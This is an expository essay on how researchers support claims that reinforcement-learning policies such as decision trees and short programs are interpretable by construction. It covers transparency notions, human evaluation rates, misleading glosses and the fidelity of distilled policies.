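# Evidence standards for claims that a learned policy is interpretable by construction

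## What it means to call a policy interpretable by construction

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation (a state), takes an action and receives a number as reward, after which the situation changes and the cycle repeats. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much total reward, or return, as possible over a whole episode. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell what the agent will do next by looking at the weights. Some researchers therefore produce policies in another form, such as a decision tree or a short program, and call them interpretable by construction, meaning that the form itself should make the policy understandable without a separate explanation.

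In a standard exercise, a pole is hinged on a cart that runs along a track, and the agent can push the cart left or right. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's speed, the pole's angle, and the speed at which the pole is tipping. The agent earns a point for every time step that the pole stays up. One complete policy for this task is to push right if the pole leans right and push left otherwise. This policy may not be good, but anyone can read it and say which way the agent will push for any angle of the pole.

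Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, want policies that people can inspect for safety before deployment, in driving or medicine for instance. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, explain why inspection is needed. For a complex task, nobody can list every scenario in which the system may fail, so tests alone cannot show that it is safe, and people resort to checking its reasoning.

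### The families of readable policy

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests that a reader follows from the top down to a leaf, which names the action. The pole rule is a tree with one test and two leaves. Researchers often obtain a tree by distillation, training it to copy a neural network, as *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) does with an algorithm called VIPER. Ordinary trees can compare only one number at a time with a threshold. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a boundary along the diagonal y = x. Comparing y with x would take one test, but a tree that can test only x or only y needs a staircase of small tests, which is about as uninformative to a human reader as network weights. Oblique trees avoid the staircase by testing combinations of inputs. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree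 Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) adds the difference between each pair of inputs, so that in Pong a single test can compare the player's position with its previous position. In the paper's Atari experiments, no ordinary tree came close to the score of the network it copied, whereas oblique trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the network on six games out of eight.

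The second family consists of programs. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) fix a small programming language and a template, then search within the template for a program that earns a high reward. Their accelerator program for a simulated racing car uses two of the 29 available sensors, the car's position on the track and the engine speed. It aims for an engine-speed reading of 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 elsewhere. Verma and colleagues say that the language and the template "characterize what we consider 'interpretable'", so their programs are interpretable by stipulation. More recently, in *Code to Control* (2026), a language model proposes the program's structure and numerical optimisation can set the constants. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a coding agent such as Codex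 or Claude Code reads the environment's source code, writes a policy and revises it after watching it run. The finished program acts without the language model.

Symbolic formulas and logical rules are similar to programs. A formula computes the action, or its probability, from the state by ordinary arithmetic. For example, a formula for the pole might set the push to ten times the angle plus the tipping speed. *S-REINFORCE* (2023) finds formulas by symbolic regression, which searches for the one that best fits the action probabilities of a neural network. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) defines a logical policy as a set of rules that lead from features of the environment to actions. One rule in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is to pick up X if X is a key, Y is a door, and the two have the same colour. In both papers,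 the rules only guide the training of a neural network, whereas *GRAIL* (2026) builds the policy itself out of logical rules and gives each a numerical weight.

A concept bottleneck model reaches its decision in two steps. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes the model as f(g(x)), where g turns the raw input x into values for concepts that people have named, and f computes the output from those values alone. Its model for knee X-rays first predicts ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and then uses them to predict the severity of the arthritis. A radiologist who thinks a bone spur is an artefact can overwrite that value and see how the grade changes. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to Atari games. Its agent extracts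 objects from the screen, computes relations between them such as distance and speed, and picks its action with a decision tree over those relations. The second step is not always this easy to read. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the "interpretable" policy for the pole task is itself a neural network with two layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those two layers alone, so any interpretability it has comes mostly from the names of its inputs.

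### Interpretable models and explained models

All four families differ from post hoc explanation, in which something other than the policy supplies the explanation after training. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes interpretable models from explained ones. An interpretable model has a constrained form that makes it useful to someone or consistent with the known structure of its domain, and it provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what it computes. An explained model is still a black box, but a second model reproduces most of its outputs.

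Rudin, who wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, points out that a second model built to explain a black box cannot be fully faithful to it. If it were, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. Even when their outputs agree, the two models may use different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions quite accurately by using race, even if the black box does not explicitly use it.

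Whether a learned policy is interpretable by construction depends on how the readable model is used as well as on its form. If a team distils a network into a decision tree and the tree then controls the robot, the tree is the policy, and the team can reasonably call it interpretable by construction. The same tree is only a post hoc explanation if the network stays in control. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) separate methods that learn a readable policy directly from methods that convert an existing network, and they observe that a conversion explains the approximating model and "not the original policy". Conversion remains common. For example, *ReShap* (2026) records each state a trained network visits and the action it takes there, then fits decision trees and regressions to that record as a compact surrogate.

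### What transparency can mean

Even if the readable form is the one in use, it is still unclear what makes a policy count as readable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers declared their models interpretable as if this were an axiom, and separated three notions that the word "interpretable" had conflated. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still classifies its models by these notions.

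Simulatability, the strictest standard, requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton notes that this could refer to the size of the whole model or to the computation behind a single output, and that the two differ greatly for trees. A full tree ten tests deep contains 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves, but each decision uses only ten of the tests. A reader could therefore check a given action in a minute without understanding the whole policy.

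Lipton concludes from this that no form is interpretable in itself, which papers on tree policies do not always take into account. A deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. On the pole task, a network with four inputs, two hidden units and one output has 13 parameters, while the tree just described has 1,023 thresholds. Glanois and colleagues make the same point about policies, and recent authors treat the problem as a practical one. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, observe that rules extracted from trained policies often remain too complex to understand, and they propose a procedure for simplifying them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* caps the depth of its trees.

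Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation in the model to have an intuitive explanation. This rules out a short tree over obscure inputs. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), on trees that assign people to treatments, treats this as a separate requirement called variable interpretability, because a threshold on a heavily transformed variable may mean nothing to the person who has to apply it. Lipton warns that even parameters that look intuitive can depend on which other inputs are included. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

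A policy can do well on one of these notions and poorly on the other. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) includes a program that assigns factory jobs to machines by choosing among standard dispatching rules. It takes five named concepts as input, including the share of machines that are free and a measure of balance in the shortest remaining operation times. The program multiplies each concept by a weight, adds a constant, and selects the rule "most work remaining" if the total is above zero. If all five concepts are 0.5, the total is 0.235 and the program selects that rule. If the balance measure, whose weight is −1.84, rises to 0.7 and the other concepts stay the same, the total falls to −0.133. The program then computes a second weighted sum, which is 0.307, and selects "least operations remaining". Anyone with a calculator can do this for any state, so the program is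 simulatable. It is much harder to say why the weight should be −1.84 or what a factory manager should make of it.

Lipton's remaining notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but nobody can give a comparable guarantee for deep networks. Glanois and colleagues put less weight on this notion because they are concerned with trained policies. That seems right, since people can read a small tree even if it was distilled from an opaque network.

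### How to test for understanding

Lipton's notions describe what a reader should be able to do, but not how to test whether readers can do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort such tests into three levels. In the most demanding, which they call application-grounded, real users carry out the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the model's help, and the experimenter measures whether they catch more errors. A proper comparison includes explanations that humans wrote for the same purpose.

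Human-grounded tests use human participants but simplify the task so that laypeople can do it. In forward simulation, participants receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would produce a different one. In a less expensive variant, participants see two explanations and choose the better one.

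Functionally-grounded tests involve no people. The researcher computes a proxy, such as the number of nodes in a tree, and reports that it has improved. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider these tests most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model or the proxy. They noticed that researchers often declare a class of models interpretable and then optimise within it, and wrote that this practice rests on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

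Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, report that the field has no consistent definition or test of inherent explainability and tends to assume that regressions and decision trees are explainable. Their criterion requires a claim about what each part of a model does, and what each combination of parts does, with evidence that every claim is true. By this criterion, a sparse neural network might be explainable when a large regression is not. *DiPRL* (2026), which presents a method for learning readable policies in the form of programs, lists among its limitations that someone should verify whether the programs improve interpretability.

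### A chain of five links

The phrase "interpretable by construction" thus packs several claims into one. Anyone who wants to rely on such a policy for safety needs all of the following:

1. The displayed policy is the one that acts.
2. Its inputs mean what their names say.
3. It is small enough to read.
4. People can predict its actions.
5. People can use it to judge whether the behaviour is what they want.

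Each link needs its own evidence. Even if the pole rule really does control the cart, the phrase "the pole leans right" may stand for the output of a camera system that confuses the pole with its shadow, or for a concept score that carries extra information by leakage. Even if the sensors are sound, a reader may struggle to predict what the policy will do, because it could be a tree of 1,023 accurately labeled tests. A short policy can also be hard to predict. The racing program of Verma and colleagues has only two branches, but before naming the acceleration a reader must add up the errors in the last five engine-speed readings, subtract the latest reading from the one before it, and weight each result by the right constant.

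Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels only partly match this chain. Without recruiting participants, a researcher can count a tree's nodes, which bears on the third link, or compare the tree's actions with those of the network it copies, which bears on the first. Forward simulation tests the fourth link, and application-grounded experiments test the fifth. The second link concerns how the inputs relate to the world, which can't be established by testing whether readers understand the policy. Passing a test of a later link also doesn't make up for failing an earlier one. If participants perfectly predict a printed tree while a network does the driving, the result shows only that they understand the tree.

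The gap between the fourth link and the fifth is easy to overlook because prediction feels like understanding. A reader of the pole rule can predict every push, but the rule does not include the cart's position. Whether a long run of pushes will carry the cart off the end of its track depends on masses, forces and timing that are also missing from the rule. Merry and colleagues allow for this by limiting their criterion to claims about what the model does, so a model can pass it and still be wrong about the world.

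## Showing the rules as evidence

Authors usually support the claim that a learned policy is readable by printing one or a few of the learned rules, trees or programs, with a sentence or two of English describing what they do. Readers find that the printed examples make sense and are expected to conclude that the method produces policies people can understand.

In an early case, Verma and colleagues print a racing car's acceleration program in full and explain that the track position determines which of two controllers runs, and that the chosen controller needs only the engine speed. They call interpretability "a qualitative metric" that "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments", describe their programs as "human-readable by construction", and offer the printed program as the example. They tested their other claims experimentally by timing laps, measuring how smoothly the car steered,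 blocking its sensors and running it on tracks not used in training. They could have tested readability too, since Doshi-Velez and Kim had described forward simulation a year earlier.

The practice looks much the same eight years later. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for air. Neural networks carry out the surfacing, fighting and rescuing, and in one version a short program picks among these skills at every step. It picks surfacing if oxygen is low or all divers are on board. Otherwise it picks fighting if an enemy is close, rescuing if a diver is available, and fighting if neither is the case. Emunds and colleagues assess interpretability "by inspecting" this program and conclude that the high-level decisions are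 fully transparent. They also count its rules and leave a user study for future work.

The paper claims interpretability only for the choice of skill. Even so, the printed rules are odd evidence about a learned policy, because the agent did not learn them. A language model or a person writes the rules, and they stay fixed during training. The agent learns the networks that move the submarine, which are not shown.

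### How rarely authors test the claim

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest count of tests with people, and its result is the bleakest. The team searched Scopus with a professional librarian and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI, of which only 253 contained terms that suggested such tests. Three reviewers scored each of the 253 and discarded 16 as off topic. They found that 128 had run some kind of human study, or 0.7% of the 18,254. Some of the remaining 109 claimed to be explainable by design and therefore to need no human experiments.

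The 0.7% figure is probably too low because of how the search worked. It covered only titles and abstracts, and a paper entered the group of 253 only if it contained a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" is not on the list, so an abstract that reports "a user study with 40 participants" would fail the filter, as would one that didn't mention its experiment. The team counted the other 18,001 papers as untested without opening them. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

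Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share of papers with human studies to only 7%. They also used a generous definition of a human study. Thirteen of the 128 papers they counted did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable or preferred it to an obviously worse alternative.

A tenfold allowance may still be too small. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed the main text of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 22% tested the method with people, about thirty times the rate Suh and colleagues reported. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing. Fewer than a quarter of the papers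 with a user study, or about one in twenty of all the papers, recruited experts in the field of application. The share of purely anecdotal papers fell over the years, while the share with user studies stayed near 20%.

The samples differ. Leading conferences may demand more than the average outlet in Scopus, and Nauta and colleagues did not check appendices, which may contain some user studies. It seems best to treat 0.7% as a lower bound and one in five as the better estimate for prominent work. Nauta and colleagues also found that some authors skipped quantitative evaluation because they considered their architecture inherently interpretable.

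Neither count is specifically about policies. For explainable reinforcement learning, Suh and colleagues cite a review by Wells and Bednarz in which 17 of 25 papers had no user tests. The worst result comes from temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold always, eventually or within a window of time, which researchers use to specify what a robot may do and to describe observed behaviour. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviews papers from 2012 to 2022 that connect temporal logic with interpretability, and finds 25 that claimed people could interpret the formulas. None had tested this on anyone other than their own authors. Three cited social science to support their approach, but none of them used it in their method.

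Siu and colleagues scored these papers one by one, so the filter that weakens the larger count is not a problem here, although 25 papers from a single query is a small sample. Siu is an author of both counts. One of their examples includes the condition G[470,491](z < 1.69), which means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Papers in this literature present such formulas with English translations written by hand, but a later user who gets a new formula from the same method has no translation. Siu and colleagues later tested such formulas on people, with discouraging results.

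In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) say that explainable reinforcement learning relies mostly on user studies, and object that such studies serve one audience and give inconsistent results across groups. They want computed metrics for logical rules. Their description of the field is hard to reconcile with the review by Wells and Bednarz. The worry about audiences is reasonable, since a study with students may reveal little about engineers. But it applies even more strongly to papers that only display their rules, because the only people known to have understood those rules are the researchers who published them.

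### A gloss that nearly fits

Mountain Car is a standard exercise in which a car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must rock back and forth to build momentum. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a complete policy for this task. The documentation on Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* page explains the quantities involved. The state consists of the car's position x, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity v, between −0.07 (leftward) and 0.07 (rightward). The car can push left, push right or coast. The policy computes a score for each action and takes the highest:

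- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- coast: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

Kohler and colleagues print this policy to show how they translate policies into a common format before measuring them, and they don't explain it in English. Anyone who knows the task could summarize it as pushing the car in the direction it is already moving, which is how to rock a car out of a valley. That summary fits the policy in some states but not in others. It fits near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, where the policy pushes right when the car moves right at 0.01 and left when the car moves left at 0.01.

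| Position | Velocity | Score, left | Score, coast | Score, right | Policy | Gloss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.01 | −0.22 | −0.30 | 0.52 | right | right |
| −0.5 | −0.01 | 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.35 | left | left |
| −0.5 | −0.005 | 0.24 | −0.64 | 0.39 | right | left |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.40 | 0.14 | left | right |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | −0.37 | 0.21 | 0.15 | coast | right |

When the car rolls left at only 0.005, the policy pushes right, against the motion. At x = 0, it pushes left although the car is moving right. High on the right-hand hill, with the car moving right at 0.04, the policy does not push.

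Setting the scores for left and right equal gives the line v = 0.044x + 0.013. Wherever the policy does not coast, it pushes right if the velocity is above this line and left if it is below. The gloss puts the line at zero everywhere, which is correct only at x = −0.30. To the left of that point, the policy also pushes right when the car is rolling slowly left, at speeds of up to 0.04 at the far left end of the track, which is more than half the maximum. To the right of it, the policy also pushes left when the car is rolling slowly right. The gloss gives the wrong action in about 24% of the area of permitted positions and velocities. The car does not visit all of these states equally often, so the error rate during an actual drive could be higher or lower.

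This is a problem with the gloss, not necessarily with the policy. The gloss came from knowledge of the task, and the first two rows of the table seemed to confirm it. The policy has only two inputs and nine constants, which is about as small as a printed policy gets, yet hardly anyone would notice the exceptions by looking at the constants.

A gloss can also be true but leave out most of what matters. Verma and colleagues print an acceleration program for each of their two tracks, and the sentence about track position and engine speed fits both. Suppose the engine speed has been 0.1 below its target for the last five readings. The program for the harder track, Aalborg, multiplies the current shortfall by 3.97 and the accumulated shortfall by 0.01, which adds 0.40 and 0.005 to the acceleration. The program for the other track uses weights of 0.95 and 5.02, which add 0.10 and 2.51. The Aalborg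 program therefore responds almost entirely to the current error and the other almost entirely to the accumulated error, a difference that the gloss leaves out.

### What a printed policy can prove

A printed policy, together with its score, proves that a policy of that length can do the task that well, which refutes the claim that the task needs a large network. Other people can also run, edit and check the printed policy. Verma and colleagues used a symbolic verification tool to prove that their printed acceleration program limits jerky driving. If the last six engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The proof holds whether or not anyone finds the program easy to understand.

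Showing the rules also lets readers catch mistakes. Verma and colleagues print a two-line program for Mountain Car. Under Gymnasium's documented action codes, it pushes left if the position is below 0.2498 and the velocity is above 0.0035, and otherwise pushes right. Below that position, it therefore pushes against the car's motion in both directions, except when the car is moving right very slowly. This drains the momentum the car needs, so the car never leaves the valley. Each step scores −1 and an episode ends after 200 steps, so the program should score −200, but Verma and colleagues report −108 and −144 for their Mountain Car programs, depending on how they tuned the constants. Perhaps an inequality sign was flipped in the paper, since reversing the second comparison gives a sensible strategy of rocking the car back and forth.

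Printing the policy made this slip possible to find, which nobody could have done in a table of network weights. But a printed policy is not sufficient evidence on its own. This program is short and legible, yet the printed text does not appear to be the policy that produced the score.

Even a flawless display of the rules proves only that such a policy exists, yet authors tend to conclude more. Kohler and colleagues criticise a paper by Mansour and colleagues for this. Mansour and colleagues prove that a small oblique tree can always solve a certain class of mazes, and infer that mazes need not force a choice between performance and interpretability. The proof is more general than any printed example, but it does not establish whether people can read such trees, and Mansour and colleagues did not check.

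The examples in a paper may also be unrepresentative. Nauta and colleagues warn that they are "potentially cherry-picked", and this can mislead readers even when the researchers are honest. Most training methods involve chance, so researchers run them several times from different random seeds, the numbers that start the random generator. Suppose that a method produces a readable program in one run out of five. Ten runs would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of producing at least one readable program for the paper to show, but someone who used the method once would have an 80% chance of getting an unreadable one. The Mountain Car policy that Kohler and colleagues show is one of roughly 40,000 that they trained, but this does no harm because they base their conclusions on measurements across the collection.

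The names in the rules can also mislead. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", labels that credit a program with the ability its author hopes it has. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his example of a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". McDermott wrote that, until proven innocent, this researcher is "merely begging the question" and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding, a remedy the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) also recounts.

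The same exercise works on a printed policy. In the Seaquest program of Emunds and colleagues, conditions have names such as `oxygen_low` and `enemy_closeby`, and skills have names such as `rescue_divers`. With neutral names, the program becomes: do P1 if G1 or G2 holds; otherwise do P2 if G3 holds; otherwise do P3 if G4 holds; otherwise do P2. The order of the decisions is still clear, but everything that made the program seem sensible is gone. To recover what the names conveyed, a reader would need the code that defines a low oxygen level and a nearby enemy, and evidence that the network called `rescue_divers` does rescue divers. Emunds and colleagues provide some of that evidence in training curves for each skill, but the program listing does not include it.

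Names and glosses reinforce each other, because a plausible name suggests a gloss, which the reader then finds confirmed. Verma and colleagues print one program with neutral names and no gloss. Their policy for balancing a pole on a cart pushes left if the sum of recent values of h0 is greater than the latest value of h3, and right otherwise. In the simulator's sensor order, h0 is the cart's position and h3 is the speed at which the pole tips, so the policy does not use the pole's angle. Few readers would guess from the neutral names that the program involves a pole.

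### Making displays stronger

Authors could fix much of this with little effort. The simplest improvement is to publish the policy from every seed, in an appendix or a code repository if the paper has no room. Readers could then see how often the method produces a short policy and whether the runs agree. If ten runs earn the same return with ten quite different programs, a careful reading of one will not explain the next policy the method produces.

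When authors can print only one policy, they should fix the rule for choosing it before they run the experiments. The rule could be "the run with the median return" or "the first seed", but it also has to name the candidates it applies to. Verma and colleagues came close to this. Their search allowed up to five nested "if" statements, and when two programs had lap times within a second of each other, it chose the one with fewer. However, on the easier of their two tracks, they also report a program with no "if" whose laps were only 0.04 seconds slower than those of the program they print, which has one. The preference for simplicity evidently did not extend to programs from separate experiments. Picking the simplest policy is a sensible way to choose what to deploy, but its drawback for display is that readers see the method at its neatest.

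Authors should print their method's longest policy next to its neatest. The claim that a method yields readable policies is most likely to fail on the longest one, and readers who see it can judge how bad the worst case is. Emunds and colleagues print a 16-rule policy for Seaquest, but it comes from NUDGE, the older method they compare theirs with. Their own method's policy has four rules.

The gloss needs its own check, which is easy for many policies because a sentence like "Push the way you are moving" is itself a policy. Authors can write it as a line of code, run it alongside the printed policy, and report how often the two choose the same action and where they differ. For the Mountain Car policy, this check would show a disagreement when the car is rolling slowly left at x = −0.5, where a reader who trusted the gloss would wrongly expect a push to the left.

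## Whether the displayed policy is the one that acts

An explanation can fit a printed policy perfectly and still mislead readers about the agent, because a different policy may be choosing the agent's actions. Researchers produce readable policies in four ways, and the requirements for faithfulness differ for each.

Researchers can train the readable policy itself and deploy it. The printed policy then only has to match the code that runs, including its constants, any rescaling of the inputs and any randomness in the choice of action. They can still differ. The two-line Mountain Car program of Verma and colleagues apparently could not have earned its reported score as printed.

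Researchers can train a soft tree and then convert it into an ordinary one. A soft tree sends each state down both branches of every split, with weights that add up to one, and combines the outputs of all its leaves. The soft tree earns the reward during training, but readers see the ordinary tree. Faithfulness requires that the ordinary tree controls the agent and that the reported return is measured with that tree in control.

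Researchers can distil an expert network and deploy the copy in its place. The copy does not have to agree with the network everywhere, since the network no longer chooses the actions and some disagreements may be improvements. However, the copy needs its own tests. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, a network and the 31-node tree distilled from it both played a toy version of Pong perfectly in ordinary test games. Formal verification then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle oscillates and may miss the ball, a fault the network did not have.

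Finally, they can let the network keep choosing the actions and offer the copy as an explanation of it. This is the most demanding case because the copy must match the network in every state where someone relies on the explanation, even if the copy earns a high return.

### How a network becomes a tree

The simplest form of distillation is behaviour cloning. The researcher runs the expert network, records each state it reaches and the action it takes there, and fits a tree to those pairs. The weakness is that the data cover only the states the expert reaches. A good network rarely lets the pole lean far, so the data contain few steep angles. If the tree makes one small mistake, the pole leans further than it did under the network. The tree was fitted to few examples of such states, so a second mistake is more likely.

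*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how much the copy's mistakes can compound. Suppose the copy picks a wrong action with probability ε on the expert's states, and an episode lasts T steps. At each step the chance of a first mistake is about ε, and in the worst case that mistake spoils all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. The expected number of mistakes over the whole episode can therefore be as high as T²ε, instead of Tε. The paper cites an example in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If the model errs 1% of the time when the previous item is correct, the paper's formula gives about 76 mistakes in a sequence of 200, compared with two if mistakes didn't compound.

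Cloning can avoid this worst case. Foster, Block and Misra's *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a copy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert that uses the same rule at every step, they prove that the shortfall in return need only grow in proportion to T. But their main results assume that the family of candidate copies contains the expert. This may be reasonable when one network copies another, but a 50-node tree will almost never reproduce a network with thousands of weights.

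The algorithm of Ross and colleagues, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), gathers data in the places where the copy goes:

1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and train a first copy on them.
2. Run the copy and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up the action that the expert would take in each of those states, and add these pairs to the data.
4. Train a new copy on all the data so far, and return to step 2.

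Because the copy chooses the actions, its mistakes bring steep pole angles into the data, and the expert supplies the right push for each. After the last round, the researcher keeps the copy that does best in validation. Ross and colleagues prove that its total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate on states that the copies reach. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 200, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the bound is 1 plus the constant, compared with 40 for cloning. If one wrong push can drop the pole for good, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

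DAgger does seem to help in practice. Among the roughly 40,000 policies that Kohler and colleagues distilled, behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger both on classic control tasks such as the pole and on simulated robots. With the best distillation method, the copies almost always matched their experts on the classic tasks, but on average they still fell short on the robots and on Atari games.

DAgger treats all states as equally important, whereas VIPER uses a variant called Q-DAgger that concentrates on states where a mistake is expensive. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the expert from then on, and let V(s) be the total if it follows the expert from the start. The weight of a state is

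w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

which is the cost of the worst possible action there. Suppose that V is 100 when the pole is upright and that even the worse push leaves 99. The weight is 1. If the pole is about to fall and the worse push leaves only 5, the weight is 95. VIPER draws its training states in proportion to these weights, so the dangerous state is 95 times as likely to be drawn, and the tree spends its limited number of tests where they matter.

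On Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. This advantage may not extend to trees small enough to read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compared VIPER with an unweighted method on trees at most five tests deep. On a pole task with a maximum score of 500, VIPER's trees averaged 457 and the unweighted ones 446. On LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land softly between two flags, VIPER's trees averaged −200 and the unweighted ones −197.

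The weights also depend on the expert. Some training methods produce a network that gives action probabilities but no Q values. VIPER then uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead, so the weight depends on how low a probability the network gives its least likely action. The weight may therefore be larger in a state where little is at stake than in one where a mistake would be fatal.

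### Agreement and return

The usual measure of how well a copy matches its expert is fidelity, the share of test states in which both pick the same action:

F = (1/|S|) × Σ 1{π_copy(s) = π_expert(s)}

The sum runs over the set S of test states, and the term in braces is 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. If the two policies match in 780 of 1,000 states, fidelity is 78%.

A copy with high fidelity can still depart from its expert frequently over a whole episode. If agreement at each step were independent of the other steps, a copy with 95% fidelity would match its expert throughout a 200-step episode with probability 0.95^200, or about 0.0035%. With 99% fidelity the probability would be about 13%, and matching the expert throughout 90% of episodes would require 99.95% fidelity. Steps are not actually independent, because disagreements cluster in difficult situations, and after the first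 disagreement the copy may enter states that the test set did not contain. Many disagreements are also harmless, because the direction of the agent's push hardly matters when the pole is upright and still.

*ReShap* shows that a copy with higher fidelity to its expert can earn a much lower return. Its copies are decision trees, logistic regressions and linear regressions. One expert was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q for each action and takes the highest. It played LunarLander, where the agent can fire one of three engines or do nothing. The tree agreed with the DQN in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%, but the tree earned 45.6% of the DQN's return and the logistic regression earned 198.4%.

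The returns for all three LunarLander experts, as percentages of the expert's own return, were:

| Algorithm that trained the expert | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1471.0 |

Linear regression does badly because it treats the action numbers as quantities. A state halfway between action 0 (do nothing) and action 2 (fire the main engine) therefore yields action 1, which fires the left engine. Percentages of the DQN expert's score also don't show how good the expert was. If the DQN averaged 50 points, 198.4% of that would be 99, far below the 241 that a network earned in the experiments of Marton and colleagues.

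The VIPER paper proves a result that explains how a less faithful copy can get a higher return. The copy's average shortfall in return equals the average sum, over the states it reaches in an episode, of V minus Q for the copy's action. A disagreement with the expert adds nothing to this sum if it is harmless, adds a lot if it is fatal, and reduces the sum if the copy's action is better than the expert's. Fidelity counts all of these disagreements equally, but the logistic regression evidently gained more return from its disagreements with the DQN than it lost.

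The VIPER paper also constructs an extreme case. An expert walks left along a row of states, then turns down at one state to collect a reward of T, the number of steps in the episode. A policy that always goes left misses the turn and earns nothing, while one that always goes right reaches the other end of the row and collects slightly less than T. For a 30-step episode, the paper's formulas give the leftward policy a fidelity of about 97% and a return of 0, and the rightward policy a fidelity of about 3% and a return of more than 29 out of 30.

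High fidelity can also be trivial. One of *ReShap*'s experts for the Atari game MsPacman took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. The tree copied from it is a single leaf that always outputs that action, and *ReShap* rightly treats the match as uninformative. Less extreme cases are easier to miss. For example, a rule that always brakes has 90% fidelity to an expert that brakes in 90% of states.

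### When the copy only explains

*ReShap* takes return as its primary measure and fidelity as a secondary diagnostic. That makes sense if the copy will replace the network, but fidelity should come first if the copy is meant to explain it. Anyone who used the logistic regression to learn what the DQN does would be wrong about its action in 27% of the test states, and would also think the DQN flies much better than it does. *ReShap* calls its copies behaviourally consistent with the expert because every training label comes from the expert, but a small model may not be able to reproduce those labels.

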